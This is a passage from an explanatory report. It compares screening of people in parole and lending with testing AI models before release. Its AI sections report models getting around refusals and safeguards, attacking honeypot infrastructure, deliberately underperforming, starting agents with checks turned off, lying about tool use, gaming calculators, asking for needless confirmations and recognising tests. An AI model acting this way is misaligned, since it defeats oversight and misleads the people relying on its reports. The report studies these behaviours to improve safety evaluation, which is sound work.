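|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face meetings per month | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Arrested | 37% | 33% |
| Broke a condition of release | 65% | 38% |
| Returned to prison | 24% | 15% |
| Cost per person | $7,200 | $4,700 |

(The cost figures cover the 12 programmes that added supervision for people already on probation or parole.)

Petersilia and Turner warn against reading the arrest figures as a direct measure of crime. Closer supervision may have uncovered more crimes, they note, and so hidden a real fall in offending. Still, the programmes did not achieve the reduction in arrests that their supporters had hoped for.

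Many of the violations were also poor warning signs. In the California and Texas programmes, people who broke the conditions of their release were generally no more likely to be arrested for a new crime than people who did not. Officers sent people back to prison for missed curfews and failed drug tests without evidence that this prevented other crimes. The New Zealand parole research suggests that frequent, careful reassessment can improve short-term predictions, so the problem may be how officers interpreted and used what they found.

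A later trial in Philadelphia focused on people at high risk. A model with 48 predictors identified men likely to commit a serious offence within two years, according to CrimeSolutions, and researchers randomly assigned 832 of them to intensive or ordinary probation. Hyatt and Barnes (2015) report in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime* that 40.5% of the intensive group faced a new charge within a year, compared with 41.6% of the others, and that the time to first arrest was almost identical. In the earlier trials, closer supervision might have hidden a benefit by uncovering many more crimes. That is less likely here, because the intensive group should then have been arrested sooner.

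Intensive supervision also had other effects. In the intensive group, the share of men who stopped reporting to their officer long enough to trigger an arrest warrant was 11.2 percentage points higher, and the share who spent time in the local jail was 12.3 points higher. Some people also find such supervision very intrusive. At the Oregon site in the earlier study, a quarter of those eligible for the programme instead of prison turned it down, perhaps because overcrowding meant they would serve only part of their prison sentence.

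The HOPE probation programme combined random drug tests with immediate but short jail stays for violations. Its supporters argued that the response to violations mattered more than the amount of supervision. In a randomised trial of 1,504 people at four sites, 40% of those in HOPE were rearrested, compared with 44% of those on ordinary probation, and 28% and 26% were reconvicted. HOPE did not reduce reoffending overall, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018). Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations of similar programmes and found a statistically significant but very small reduction.

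An agency may be able to cut back on supervision that achieves little. Philadelphia tested lighter supervision for low-risk people, who reported to an officer only twice a year. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia Low-Intensity Community Supervision Experiment* found that the lighter supervision had no statistically significant effect on reoffending. A screen can therefore help an agency decide whom to monitor less, even if it is too inaccurate to decide whom to release.

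### Deterrence

Monitoring can also prevent misconduct without catching anyone, if people behave better because they expect someone to notice. A screen has no such effect after admission, because it can no longer exclude a person who has passed it.

Some of the best workplace evidence comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that looked for signs of theft in sales data, comparing restaurants that had the software with those that did not have it yet. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behaviour rather than because they were replaced. Revenue rose by about 7%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*. The companies chose when to install the software, so other changes made at the same time could explain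 part of the improvement.

Denmark's expansion of its DNA database shows a similar effect on crime. Registration helps police identify people who reoffend, but involves no meetings or drug tests. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders*, found that registration reduced reoffending over the following year by up to 42%. They estimate that raising the probability of detection by 1% (from 20% to 20.2%, for example) reduces crime by more than 2%.

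The probation trials used a different kind of monitoring, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. A DNA match can identify a burglar and sales data can reveal a cashier's theft, but a meeting with a probation officer reveals little about either crime. In the 14-programme study, contact with officers averaged less than two hours a month. Participants interviewed at one site expected to be caught more often, but for breaking the conditions of their probation. In the HOPE trial, people facing quick punishment missed fewer appointments (30% against 44%), but their rearrest rate was about the same. Monitoring probably deters mainly the conduct that people think it can detect.

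In the model, if monitoring at 30% a month also deterred 29% of the 200 offenders from starting, it would reduce harm to 470 units on its own, the same level as monitoring and the screen together, without refusing 940 harmless people. Deterrence is also the only way monitoring can prevent harm that comes entirely in the first act. But it has little effect on a borrower who can't pay because they lost their job, or on a fraudster who expects to disappear before anyone can identify them.

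### Starting with small limits

An institution can also reduce the damage from a first harmful act by giving new people less access. The South African lender offered larger and cheaper loans to clients who repaid well. A small first loan limits the loss if the borrower defaults, and the prospect of a better one gives them a reason to repay.

Suppose every offender in the model would do all 12 units of harm at once, but new accounts start with a limit that allows only one unit. If all 200 offenders act immediately and the institution then closes their accounts, the total harm falls from 2,400 units to 200. If half of them wait until the institution raises their limit, the total is 1,300. Small limits prevent more harm than the screen unless more than about 69% of offenders wait. The institution also refuses nobody, although 9,800 harmless people face a small limit for a while.

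Starting small also makes it cheaper to learn how accurate a screen is. A lender that would never give a full-sized loan to an applicant with a poor score might risk a tenth of that amount and see whether the applicant repays. The result is only a rough guide to larger loans, because someone who can easily repay $100 may struggle to repay $1,000.

Some decisions don't allow this approach because they can't be carried out in part, such as operating on a patient or releasing a prisoner. For prisoners, the closest equivalent is a halfway house, which *The Effects of Halfway Houses on Criminal Recidivism* (Wong, Neilsen and colleagues, 2025) describes as a form of community supervision that provides housing and support during the return from custody.

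Low starting limits give little protection against events years later. A customer may repay perfectly for three years, earn a much higher limit, and then lose their job. The lender still needs behavioural scoring to reduce that risk.

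## How testing an AI model differs from screening a person

Unlike an employer or parole board, an AI developer can present the same temptation a thousand times to a model that doesn't remember earlier attempts, and then release exact copies of the model it tested. But one model may serve many millions of people, so even a failure too rare to appear in testing can happen often in use.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that generate text. Each model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training it. Many models can work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or an email account to carry out tasks. A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of a model before its release.

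### What developers test

*Safe for Whom?* (2025) divides most safety tests into capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure how it tends to behave. Employers make a similar distinction when they use a work sample to judge skill and an integrity test to judge honesty. Developers also test safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, which is closer to checking a workplace's security than to screening an applicant.

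An employer is usually pleased when an applicant turns out to be very capable, but a developer may have to take precautions when a model does. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risks, and requires plans for reducing the risks once a model reaches one of these levels.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety, covers all three kinds of test. OpenAI published it in September, when it released Astra. Based on the capability tests, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

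The propensity tests compared Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused command | Trying to get around a second model that had refused permission | 5% | 0% |
| Access warnings | Looking for another way past a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking the test's own infrastructure to obtain an answer | 55.4% | 0% |
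| Realistic office work | Unauthorised payments, leaked data and similar outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% |

For the honeypot test, OpenAI chose hacking problems so hard that Astra solved only 1.3% of them legitimately, and planted a second answer as bait in a part of the system that the model was not supposed to attack. The models took these tests without the safeguards that protect real users, and OpenAI warns that the honeypot result does not describe normal use.

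Developers test safeguards by trying to defeat them. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injection attacks. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

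A single success on a capability test proves that a model can do something, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have used the wrong instructions or tools. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when researchers pushed it to.

### Who runs the tests and what they decide

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, and that outside testers' findings contributed to its decision to launch. For Astra, OpenAI also included tests of alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends) by the UK government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation.

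Outside testers depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR examined how much the model could speed up AI research, but did not assess the model's alignment or check whether Anthropic had complied with its own risk thresholds. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

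Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company had the right to veto publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, such a review deserves less weight than one by people who could investigate freely and publish whatever they found.

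OpenAI released Astra despite its Critical rating. In response to the rating, it tightened security, required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and began monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools.

A developer can also screen a model's users and give them different levels of access. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has fewer of these safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

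The ratings behind these decisions involve a good deal of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's borderline risk assessments as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. He asks Anthropic to state what result would have put the model above the next biological risk threshold. Without a pass mark set in advance, an outsider can't easily tell whether the tests determined the decision.

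### What makes a model easier to test

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, explains that developers normally freeze a model's weights before they evaluate and release it. Users therefore get the same model that the testers examined. People, by contrast, can age, lose a job or fall into debt after they are screened, and such changes cause many of the defaults that a credit score fails to predict.

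A developer can run thousands of copies of the model at once. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce 99 safe answers and one dangerous one. Repeating the request shows how often each kind occurs. A job candidate who sat the same interview 100 times would remember the earlier ones, which could change the later answers.

Because every copy starts out the same, the developer can change one condition and measure the effect. When OpenAI gave the models in the office tests a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the failure rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. To measure such an effect in people, researchers usually need to randomly assign large numbers of them to different groups.

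A developer can test whether a model will steal by giving it the chance in a simulated company, where nobody gets hurt, but a bank can't test applicants by letting them steal from it. This makes the selective labels problem less severe for AI models, because the developer can observe the behaviour of a model it later decides not to release. The developer still won't learn how that model would have behaved with real users.

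Developers can also fix the model they are testing. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found before releasing GPT-6.2 that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. But a developer that keeps training a model until it passes a test may improve only its performance on that test. OpenAI therefore built several of its alignment tests after Astra's training was complete. In its fixed set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

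### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose a model has the same small chance *p* of failing in every test conversation, and the conversations are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when *p* is small,

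p ≈ 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

| Test conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per thousand | 3 million |
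| 100,000 | 3 per 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 per billion | 3 |

Whether 3,000 failures are acceptable depends on how much harm they could do. Hardly anyone will care if the model recommends the wrong film 3,000 times, but 3,000 answers with usable instructions for making a weapon could be a disaster.

The bound also assumes that each test adds new information. A developer that writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each one 1,000 times has a million conversations. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model fails, those conversations count as only 1,000 independent tests, and the upper bound is about 3 per thousand, not 3 per million.

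The choice of scenarios matters just as much. Suppose a model fails only in one kind of conversation, such as questions about poisons, which makes up 0.1% of real use. A developer that knows this can run all million tests on that kind of conversation. If the model passed them all, the developer could expect at most about 3 failures in a billion real conversations, instead of 3,000. If the tests left out that kind of conversation, the model could pass every one and still fail a million times in a billion real conversations.

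Attackers can make a failure more likely by trying repeatedly. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's internal tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure and a safeguard may block someone who keeps trying.

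Once an AI model is in use, it quickly goes through more trials than most tests include. A service with 100 million conversations a day has a million in less than 15 minutes. Because these conversations are real, the developer doesn't have to guess what users will ask. But the developer learns from them only if it can detect the failures, and by then some people may already have been harmed.

### What makes a model harder to test

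Copies of a model share its flaws as well as its strengths. Imagine a lender with 10,000 borrowers who each have an independent 1% risk of default. About 100 will default, and almost certainly no more than 130 or so. Now imagine a 1% chance that a model has a hidden flaw that would make all of its 10,000 copies fail. The expected number of failures is again 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000. (Borrowers can fail together too, as they did in the financial crisis, but rarely to this extent.)

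A shared flaw also makes monitoring more valuable, because a developer that finds a flaw in one copy of a model can correct or withdraw every copy. An employer that catches one cashier stealing learns little about the others.

Predicting a model's behaviour is also difficult because the users, tools and instructions in deployment differ from those in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that did well on benchmarks still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Even rewording a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training.

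The format of a test can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. It also found that testing a model directly gives a misleading picture of how safe it will be as an agent, when other software gives it tools and instructions. It recommends testing the model in every set-up in which developers and their customers intend to use it.

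The same answer may be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Advice on cutting calories could help most dieters but harm someone with an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* criticises tests that judge an answer without considering who asked for it. Carroll (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, adds that most evaluations cover too few situations, do not represent real use and are recognisable as tests, so they provide little evidence of how often a model will misbehave.

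The developer may also change the system after testing it. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own chatbot's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A company that builds a product on the same model with different instructions may therefore get less safe behaviour.

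Developers can update an AI model within weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports new safety tests for an update on 7 October, about two weeks after OpenAI had added the two models to Astra's system card. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists another update to Luna on 29 October. Earlier test results may no longer apply after an update, but retesting after each change provides more current ones.

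A new model also has no record of its own, and its predecessors' records are an imperfect guide. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ten weeks after releasing them (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). METR (2026) judged the new model substantially more capable on tasks with checkable answers. So by the time a developer has watched a model in use for a few months, many of its users may have moved to a different one.

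Developers can gather some evidence before release by having their own staff use a model, much as an employer uses a probation period. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found it working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with those checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so a few thousand tests could easily have missed it. But staff are not typical users, and OpenAI warns that results from its employees' coding tasks do not directly measure safety outside the company.

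### Systems that remember or learn

Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations or look up documents before they answer. These notes and documents can change the model's answers. They don't change its weights, as Oxford AIGI points out, and a developer can delete harmful ones. But a test with an empty memory may reveal little about a conversation that draws on six months of notes.

Oxford AIGI is more concerned about continual learning, in which a model's weights change during use. It gives the example of an imagined coding assistant, CodeBot, that learns from users' reactions. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If CodeBot learns that giving in usually satisfies people, it may gradually refuse fewer dangerous requests. This can happen without anyone attacking it, and the results of tests run before its release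 would then no longer describe the model in use.

Testing such a system repeatedly would help, but CodeBot might learn from the tests and get better at passing them without becoming safer. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that was tested, and retesting it automatically if it drifts further. Nobody yet has a mature method for doing this. The problem was still largely hypothetical when Oxford AIGI described it in January 2026, because the leading models did not learn continually on a large scale.

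### Certifying a product or judging a person

Engineers often test a few examples of a design and then approve every unit built to the same specification. This approach seems well suited to an AI model, since its copies are more alike than any two engines. The developer can define the conditions of use, measure how often the model fails under them, and test again whenever it changes the design. On this view, the poor record of hiring tests and parole tools is largely irrelevant, because people differ from one another and change after the test, while a model's copies are alike and stay the same until the developer retrains it.

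The case for comparing AI tests to hiring or parole is that developers want to know whether a model will respect limits in situations nobody has anticipated, when users may be trying to mislead it. This is a broader question than whether a machine part will break under a known load. Developers usually have to infer the answer from a small set of artificial situations, as an employer does from an interview. Recent models also often recognise that they are being tested, which a machine part can't do.

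Which comparison fits better depends on the whole system, not just the model.

| Feature | Closer to certifying a product | Closer to hiring or parole |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fixed until the next tested version | Change during use |
| Task | Narrow, with a clear definition of failure | Open-ended and chosen by users |
| Tools and instructions | The same in testing and in use | Differ between customers, or change after release |
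| Users | Have little reason to cause a failure | Include people looking for ways past the safeguards |
| Test inputs | A random sample of real use | Situations that testers invented |
| Awareness of testing | The model can't distinguish tests from real use | The model often can |

Suppose a company uses a model only to sort its invoices into 20 categories. It can test the model on a random sample of last year's invoices and calculate an error rate that should hold until the invoices or the model change. If the company gives the same model access to email, a web browser and a bank account, and lets staff ask for anything, that error rate is almost no help in predicting whether the model will make an unauthorised payment.

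Astra's weights stay fixed between updates, so OpenAI can measure precisely how a given version behaves in a given test. But people use Astra for a very wide range of tasks, often with tools, and some users try to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI found no attacks on the honeypots but cautioned that this did not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority in real use.

Accuracy figures for screening people don't carry over directly to AI models. An AUC of 0.70 for a parole tool describes how well it ranks many different people, while a developer is usually deciding about one model. To calculate a similar figure for AI, researchers would need the test results and later conduct of many models.

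Certification would not remove the need for monitoring either. Airlines keep inspecting engines after regulators have approved the design, because parts wear out and some faults appear only after years of flying. For AI systems that learn in use, Oxford AIGI suggests "continuous certification", in which regulators would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once.

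## How well tests before release have forecast AI behaviour in use

A developer can check how well its tests predict behaviour in use by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, then counting how often it does after release. Carroll and colleagues at OpenAI did this for several of the models behind ChatGPT. They compared forecast and actual rates for 20 kinds of behaviour, much as Kiefer and Mayock compared predicted and actual mortgage defaults.

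### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It starts with people's conversations with an earlier model, after software has removed identifying details. OpenAI picks a user's message at random and deletes everything after it. The new model then writes a reply, and another AI model grades it for misbehaviour. If the grader finds hateful content in 25 of 100,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts the same rate after release.

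After release, OpenAI samples users' conversations with the new model and applies the same grader. The forecast's error is the difference between the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

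### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts' median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

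| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it were a search.)

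The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted an increase in extremist content, but one much smaller than the fivefold rise that followed.

OpenAI's system cards report a different test, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Carroll and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three changes of model, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13, and the system-card test did so in seven.

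Results on difficult prompts can mislead because they show how a model handles situations that earlier models handled badly, while the rate of unsafe replies in use also depends on how it handles everything else. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of the difficult prompts about violent crime, up from 1.8% for GPT-5, but in use its rate for the same category fell by 44%.

The simulation's 12 to 7 lead came partly from extremism, which accounted for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. The models never failed the extremism prompts, so the test showed no change, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. Without extremism, the simulation would have been right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven. Among the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation got eight right and the prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

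The figure of 12 out of 13, like sensitivity, groups the cases by what happened, but OpenAI knows only the forecast when it decides whether to release a model. The simulated rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and the actual rate moved in the predicted direction in ten of those. This is still a good result, although it comes from only nine categories and one company's models.

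### Assuming that nothing will change

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66% of the time.

The simulation was closer for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

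The score gives the most weight to common behaviours, so a few bad forecasts can outweigh many small successes. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as the simulation forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. For both calculator hacking and fabricated facts, the simulation forecast a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate, but the behaviour became more common. A developer that relied on those two forecasts might have stopped looking for these problems.

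To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own users' conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the rates seen in use. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation did not reproduce those rates, rather than because users' requests had changed. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the version serving the public, and report that they have since fixed this.

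The simulation had one success with calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. This was a retrospective test on a single, fairly common behaviour, so it provides little evidence of how often such a search would miss something new.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which GPT-5.4 forecasts one uses. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods.

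| Version | p-value against assuming no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The final result against difficult prompts narrowly passes that threshold, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. They published all three versions, including a correction that removed much of their method's apparent advantage.

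### Traffic the study left out

The rates cover only some uses of OpenAI's models. The researchers used conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, conversations with attached files, the business version of ChatGPT, the coding product Codex, and the API, which lets other companies build products on the models.

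These exclusions matter because models may misbehave more, or differently, on long tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, reports that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.4 misrepresented whether it had completed its work in about 0.26% of replies. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a session can contain many replies and the definitions differ, but they are a reason not to apply the ChatGPT rates to coding.

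Agents are also harder to simulate. A coding agent might run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model make up plausible results for each command. It tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own staff. When a third model had to choose which of two transcripts was real, it initially picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had access to the original transcript, the code and records of similar commands. This is good evidence that the simulations are realistic, but it doesn't yet test how well the method forecasts agents' behaviour after release.

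OpenAI also graded its own models, using GPT-5 as the grader both before and after release. A close match between the forecast and the measured rate therefore shows only that the simulation predicts the grader's results. If the grader missed half of all hateful replies both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly while the true rate was twice as high.

Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For instance, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model was presenting something false as true. The grader will miss such cases if future models reveal less in their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are already weakening.

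### A forecast that depends on monitoring

Deployment simulation tests a model before release, but it needs records of how people used the previous model. To decide what the grader should look for, OpenAI also needs to know how earlier models misbehaved. It must then observe the new model in use to learn whether the forecast was right. The method therefore can't show that a developer could do without monitoring. A company that stopped collecting conversations after one release would have no recent ones to replay before the next.

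Public conversations give less accurate forecasts than a developer's own recent ones. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to make public in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Carroll and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of cases, only somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

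Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. For the dishonesty and related categories, forecasts using WildChat had an average error of 2.5 with access to the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. An outsider could therefore make a rough forecast without the developer's help, but it would be least reliable for a new kind of product, because people might use it in ways that don't resemble chats from 2023.

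Even private records go out of date. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week while a single model was in use than it changed between one model and the next. Changes in the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, because these seem from their results to better match what the next model will encounter. Lenders have a similar problem when they forecast defaults from loans made under different economic conditions.

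Records of failures can also improve other tests. OpenAI says it paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks after several incidents, then turned the failures it had seen into new tests. By its own account, changes that improved the model's results on those tests also led to safer behaviour in use. A developer can collect this kind of evidence only after some failures have happened.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

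OpenAI did not expect its simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in about 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. The company calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" tests that deliberately look for rare and severe failures.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the risk of such failures before seeing one. The 3/n bound depends only on whether the model passed or failed each test, so it is the same for a model that nearly failed as for one that was never close. Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular harmful output. For some outputs, researchers can calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, even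 if the model never produces the output during the test.

Most of the risk usually comes from a few especially effective prompts, and the more prompts a model receives, the worse the worst one will be. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n reaches. The researchers found that, for large n, it often follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten worst prompts in the test.

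Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth worst has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a failure, and the worst has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the worst prompt in 100 and the worst in 1,000. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then cause a failure about once in 60 attempts, although no prompt in the test did so more than once in 10,000.

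Small probabilities also add up across many prompts, as they do when an attacker keeps trying, so a developer could face a high overall risk even if no single prompt looked dangerous.

The researchers tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the single worst prompt were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

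A tenfold error in a forecast can be the difference between an acceptable risk and an unacceptable one, but without the forecast, a developer that saw no failures in 900 tests would know very little about the risk.

The "deployments" in this study were larger sets of artificial prompts from the same source as the test prompts, at most about a thousand times the size of the test. The results show that a small sample can predict a larger sample of the same kind, but not that it can predict what real users will do, especially attackers who change their approach after each refusal. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test prompts from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast while the model is in use, both of which again depend on monitoring.

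Another approach is to search for rare failures directly, for example by adjusting a prompt until the model misbehaves. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too unusual to matter and miss others by looking in the wrong place. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the first problem by testing methods that look for probable examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study the most likely failures. A realistic example helps developers fix a model, but they still have to estimate how often the failure will occur.

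### Whether a model can recognise a test

All of these forecasts depend on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. It may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Job applicants who exaggerate on personality questionnaires create a similar problem, but they always know they are being tested.

Carroll and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of the simulated ones. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real transcripts it mistook for tests resembled them, because people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

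Suppose, for illustration, that a model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those it classifies as real. If it recognises 99% of traditional tests, it will misbehave in about 10 of 100,000 test conversations. In real use, where it mistakes 5.4% of conversations for tests, it will misbehave in about 946 of 100,000. The traditional test would therefore underestimate the rate of misbehaviour almost a hundredfold. A simulation that the model classified as a test about as often as it does real use would give a nearly exact estimate.

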